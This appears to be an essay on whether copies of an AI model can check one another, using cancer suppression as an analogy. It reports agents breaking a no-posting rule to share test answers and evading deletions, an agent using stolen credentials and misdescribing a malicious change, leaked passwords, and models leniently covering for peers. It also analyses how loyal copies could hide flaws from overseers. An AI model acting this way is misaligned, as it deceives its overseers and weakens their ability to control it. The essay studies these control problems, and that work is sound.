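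The agents seem to have been doing timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. They were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. After finding a way to post, they asked one another for answers, pooled data and tried to learn the next question in advance. Many had the same questions as agents that had already finished, so an old answer could save a newcomer a lot of work. When one agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup with a name beginning with "ZZZ".

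The posts show that agents shared information on a large scale outside the Hugging Face incident, but they don't show any agent making a sacrifice. An agent that has already answered a question loses almost nothing by posting the answer, so *c* is again near zero and even a slight regard for others would be enough to motivate it. An agent might also post because it had benefited from the board and expected to again in the next round. The researchers could see the agents' public posts but not their private reasoning, and they couldn't establish whether all the agents ran on one model. Some of the 3,700 names on the wiki may belong to copies that helped other copies of the same model, but a reader of the posts can't tell which, and the agents who used the answers probably couldn't either.

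## Can copies keep one another in check?

When a company assigns copies of a model to check one another, the checker runs on the same weights as the copy it checks. The body is in a similar position with cancer. It has to suppress a tumour using cells that come from the same fertilised egg as the tumour, and it usually succeeds for decades.

Bodies have several safeguards. Each new body grows from a single cell, damaged cells kill themselves, most cells can divide only a limited number of times, and immune cells destroy cells that misbehave. The biologists who study these safeguards don't apply them to AI, so the parallels with copies are inferences except where a named writer draws them.

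### Starting from a single cell

Growing from one cell separates mutants from the cells they could exploit, though it doesn't prevent mutations. Suppose 1% of a parent's cells carry a selfish mutation. If each offspring grew from a random clump of 100 cells, 63% of offspring would start with at least one mutant, usually surrounded by cooperators. If each grew from a single cell, 99% would start with no mutants and 1% would consist entirely of them. The all-mutant bodies would contain no cooperators to exploit, and if the mutation harms the body, selection removes both.

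Snowflake yeast, which grows in branching clusters, gets the same benefit without releasing single cells. When a cluster breaks, a branch comes off, and every cell in that branch descends from the one at its base. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that this greatly limits the genetic differences within a cluster.

Starting each body from a single cell may matter mainly because lineages that do so also tend to set their germ line aside early. After that, a mutation in a skin or gut cell can't be passed to the next generation. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* found no significant link between a strict single-cell start and the number of cells or cell types in a body.

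Starting every session from the released weights keeps copies alike, much as growing from a single cell keeps a body's cells alike. It is more reliable in one way, because an egg can carry a new mutation while the file of weights stays the same. If a copy picks up a bad habit, the habit disappears when the company deletes that copy, which is why Shulman wanted to delete emulations before they drifted. But resetting doesn't fix a fault in the weights themselves, because every new copy starts with it. Natural selection removes a body whose cells all carry a harmful mutation, but a company that releases faulty weights has to find the fault on its own.

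Persistent memory weakens this safeguard. Suppose one session in 100 leaves a harmful note, and each new copy reads the notes from 100 earlier sessions chosen at random. Then 63% of new copies will read at least one harmful note, just as 63% of the offspring grown from clumps contained a mutant. The company may still want the memory, because the notes also record what earlier copies learned about its customers. It could have a person approve each note before new copies read it, or let each copy read only a few notes.

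A company can also exclude what its working copies write from the data that trains the next model, much as some animals set their germ line apart early in development. Otherwise a fault in those copies can get into the new model's weights, sometimes through text that has no visible connection with the fault.

### Cells that stop themselves

The gene TP53 is central to how a cell responds to its own damage. Aktipis explains in Scientific American that signals about mutations and misshapen proteins reach TP53 from elsewhere in the cell. Its protein can then stop the cell from dividing and start repairs. If the repairs aren't enough, it makes the cell kill itself. People who inherit one defective version of the gene have a lifetime cancer risk of about 90%, according to *Peto's Paradox*.

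The closest equivalent for a copy would be to stop work and call a person when it notices signs that it is malfunctioning. A false alarm would do the company little harm, since it can start another copy from the released weights. This safeguard is weak because the detector is part of the copy it is supposed to check. TP53 itself is mutated in most head and neck cancers. Likewise, a note that changes what a copy does may also change what it regards as a malfunction. None of the agents that leaked passwords after reading long memories flagged its own actions as unsafe.

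A second safeguard limits how many times a cell and its descendants can divide. Most human body cells switch off telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes. Without it, the ends shorten at each division until the cell stops dividing or dies, as *TERT promoter alterations could provide a solution for Peto’s paradox in rodents* describes. *The real war on cancer* recounts a comparison of 15 rodent species in which the two largest, the capybara and the beaver, had almost completely shut down telomerase, while all the small ones kept it highly active. These two are very distantly related, so each must have evolved this separately.

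Biologists still dispute how much protection this gives. *On the evolution of cellular senescence* notes that pigs keep telomerase active in several tissues and don't seem to get more cancer than other farm animals.

A company could put a similar limit on agents that start other agents. In the earlier example, copies carrying a note started 10% more successors than other copies and became the majority after 73 rounds. Suppose the company ends every line of copies after 50 rounds and starts again from the released weights with empty memories. By then about 10% of copies would carry the note, and the restart would remove it. The company would have to keep the copies from tampering with the software that counts the rounds. The note could still come back after the restart if a copy had saved it in a shared file.

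### Elephants and the number of safeguards

Large animals have far more cells that could become cancerous than small ones, so their safeguards have to be much better. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, estimates how much better with the formula

*p* = *C*(*ukT*)^*M*

Here *p* is the risk of a particular cancer, provided the risk is small, *C* is the number of cells that could start it, and *u* is the chance of a driver mutation per division. There are *k* divisions a year and *T* years until the animal stops breeding, and the cancer needs *M* driver mutations.

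Nunney compares the African elephant with the rock hyrax, a relative that weighs about three kilograms. The elephant is about 1,300 times heavier and breeds until about age 65, compared with 11 for the hyrax. For a bowel cancer that needs four mutations, the extra cells multiply the risk by about 1,300 and the longer life multiplies it by (65/11)⁴, or about 1,200. Together they make the risk about 1.6 million times greater. If one hyrax in a thousand got the cancer, practically every elephant with a hyrax's defences would get it.

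An elephant's cancer risk could fall to the hyrax's if its mutation rate dropped to one thirty-sixth, or if its cells needed more mutations to become cancerous. Each additional required mutation multiplies the risk by *ukT*, which is about 0.019 here, reducing it more than fiftyfold. Nunney calculates that 3.6 more would be enough, which is roughly two extra protective genes, because a cell has to lose both its versions of each.

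Elephants seem to have far more than this. *TP53 copy number expansion* counts 20 copies of TP53 in the elephant genome and one in the human genome. (Aktipis gives 40 and two because she counts the copies from each parent separately.) The paper also found that elephant cells are extremely sensitive to DNA damage, partly because the extra copies make damaged cells more likely to kill themselves.

Nunney doubts that protection against cancer explains why elephants have so many copies of TP53. Of the African elephant's 20 copies, 19 descend from a single broken duplicate. A mutation had shortened its protein from 390 amino acids to 157 before it multiplied, and 14 of the 19 now code for 88 or fewer. The number of duplicates is consistent with chance alone. Nunney accepts that one or a few may still help, and *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria*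 reports that one of them can trigger cell death. Other large animals have different defenses against cancer. Bowhead whales rely on unusually good DNA repair, according to Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*.

Elephants get cancer far less often than their size would suggest. About 5% of captive elephants die of it, compared with up to 25% of people, according to *Risk Factors for Development of Canine and Human Osteosarcoma*, which cites records of 644 elephants. The lack of a strong link between body size and cancer across species is called *Peto's paradox*.

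Biologists have recently argued over whether the paradox exists. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed 263 species and found that larger ones have more malignant tumours. They estimated that the Asian elephant gets these tumours at the rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that a modest rise doesn't remove the puzzle. Humans have 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live 30 times as long, but they don't get many orders of magnitude more cancer. Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, makes the same objection.

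Better statistics haven't settled whether cancer rises slightly with body size or not at all. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) found that heavier mammals had a higher risk of malignant tumours but a lower risk of dying from cancer, though both results are very uncertain. For many species, such studies have only a few dozen autopsies, mostly of zoo animals. Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, counts five studies using four methods, with two opposite outcomes. But neither side of the dispute finds the enormous increase in cancer that cell numbers alone would predict.

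Natural selection improved animals' safeguards as they evolved larger bodies. A company that goes from ten copies to ten thousand has to improve its safeguards itself. Nunney's formula also explains why combining several safeguards can be so effective. Their failure rates multiply, as long as one failure doesn't make the others more likely. That may not be true of copies that check one another.

### Blind spots that copies share

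A fresh copy of a model can catch a bad habit that another copy has learned, much as an immune cell can attack a tumour cell with almost the same genome because the tumour cell has changed in ways that the immune cell hasn't. If a customer service agent has a note that refunds earn high ratings, a copy without that note may well find the agent's refunds strange. But the checker shares any fault in the released weights, just as a person's immune cells share an inherited TP53 defect with the tumour.

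Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* similarly describes models with a common origin as having "shared DNA". It cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, two independent models that both get it wrong would match only a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, and using models from different companies did not remove it. The 60% figure is for different models, so copies of one model presumably share even more of their errors.

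Suppose a testing agent misses one flaw in five, and half of the flaws it misses are blind spots that come from its weights. Every copy then misses 10% of all flaws, and misses each of the others with a probability of 1/9, independently of the other copies. The share that *n* copies all miss is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^*n*

With fully independent checkers, it would be 0.2^*n*.

| Checkers | Flaws that independent checkers all miss | Flaws that copies all miss |
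|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | Almost none | 10.0% |

The numbers are invented, but any blind spot in the weights sets a similar floor on how many errors the copies miss. The second copy is well worth having because it catches almost half of what the first one missed. Further copies add very little, and they make the result look more trustworthy than it is because their approvals seem like independent opinions.

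Eric Drexler, a researcher who has proposed building AI systems from many parts that check one another, concludes that for some purposes several copies have to count as a single source of information. They may all give the same misleading answer to the same input, and even when their inputs differ, their misleading answers may support one another. He would therefore use different models for many pairs of roles, such as designer and tester. Gradient Institute also recommends using models with a different training history, along with human review and fixed rules. It would treat unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar question as a possible warning sign.

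### An analyst that was too kind

A checker may also see a fault and judge it too gently. Gradient Institute warns of *self-preference bias*, a model's tendency to rate its own style of reasoning more favourably, though it gives no figure for the strength of the bias. A testing agent with this bias will tend to approve of the writing agent's code because it would have written similar code itself.

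METR warned that the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that analysed the Hugging Face attack could be too kind to the attacking agents, and it gives an example. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and described the change as something harmless. The analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another analyst to review the behaviour, the second analyst replied that the first might have made it sound *too* concerning, since the other agents had approved the change and, as far as the attacker knew, the project's owner might have too.

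METR found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of whichever agent it was reading about. METR didn't catch an analyst lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

This doesn't establish that a model is lenient toward its copies. Nearly all the attackers ran on a different OpenAI model, and METR doesn't say which model this attacker used. The analysts also made mistakes that had nothing to do with leniency. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. Sol may simply accept what it reads as true. To distinguish that from leniency toward copies, someone would have to give the same records to an unrelated model and compare the results.

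Either way, a company would get a milder account of the misconduct than it should. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes. But the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and people couldn't have done the same investigation in the time available.

### When copies make good checkers

Copies can still usefully check one another, especially when the facts can settle a disagreement. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and review one another's findings. A separate agent then decided which findings were valid and new. The group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Agents that searched separately found 21, using about a quarter as much computation.

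Peer review doesn't explain that gap, because about half of the group's findings came from parts of the programs that the separate agents weren't told to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewers were wrong. Still, in this kind of work a copy can check another's claim instead of trusting it, and the agents had no evident reason to protect one another's false findings.

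Some models are good at noticing when another agent's reports are inconsistent. In a different Anthropic experiment, an agent had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent that it might. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The agent could catch the liar because the reports overlapped, so a lie eventually contradicted an honest report. This method would fail against a blind spot that copies share, because scouts that all made the same mistake wouldn't contradict one another.

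No agent on the message board brought in a person, but copies have sometimes done so, as in many of the truces over the shared program. Those copies, however, had a dispute they couldn't easily settle otherwise, whereas an inspector may have to report a copy that would much rather not be reported.

### Loyal copies make poor inspectors

The concern for one another that makes copies good teammates can make them bad inspectors. Suppose the testing agent gains 2 points for reporting a flaw, and the report costs the writing agent 5. If the tester adds *r* times the writer's points to its own, it reports the flaw only when

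2 > 5*r*

so *r* has to be below 0.4. Copies with an *r* above 2/3, enough to make them cooperate in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, would be trustworthy in the first sense, but with these payoffs they would hide every flaw from the company. An immune cell has no such conflict, since sparing a tumour does nothing for the genes it shares with the rest of the body.

The company can change these numbers. If it gives the tester more than 5 points for reporting a flaw, even a tester with an *r* of 1 will report it. If it doesn't penalise the writer for flaws the tester finds before release, the tester has no penalty to protect the writer from. It could also train both copies to care about keeping the customers' payments safe. Reporting the flaw would then serve the writer's goal too, and the copies could be loyal to the same people without covering for each other.

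Using a different company's model as the tester would help with shared blind spots, but the tester might still favor the model it tests. In the peer-preservation study, models raised the scores of failing peers that weren't copies of them.

Anthropic mentions courts, peer review and reputation as other ways people keep inspectors honest, and observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose". A company could record which copies' reports turned out to be true, but the record would mean little if the company reset those copies every night. A copy that restarts each day from the released weights loses any bad habits from the day before, but it also has no reputation of its own to protect. If the company attached the reputation to the model instead, every copy would share it, and a tester that exposed the writer's mistake would damage its own reputation.
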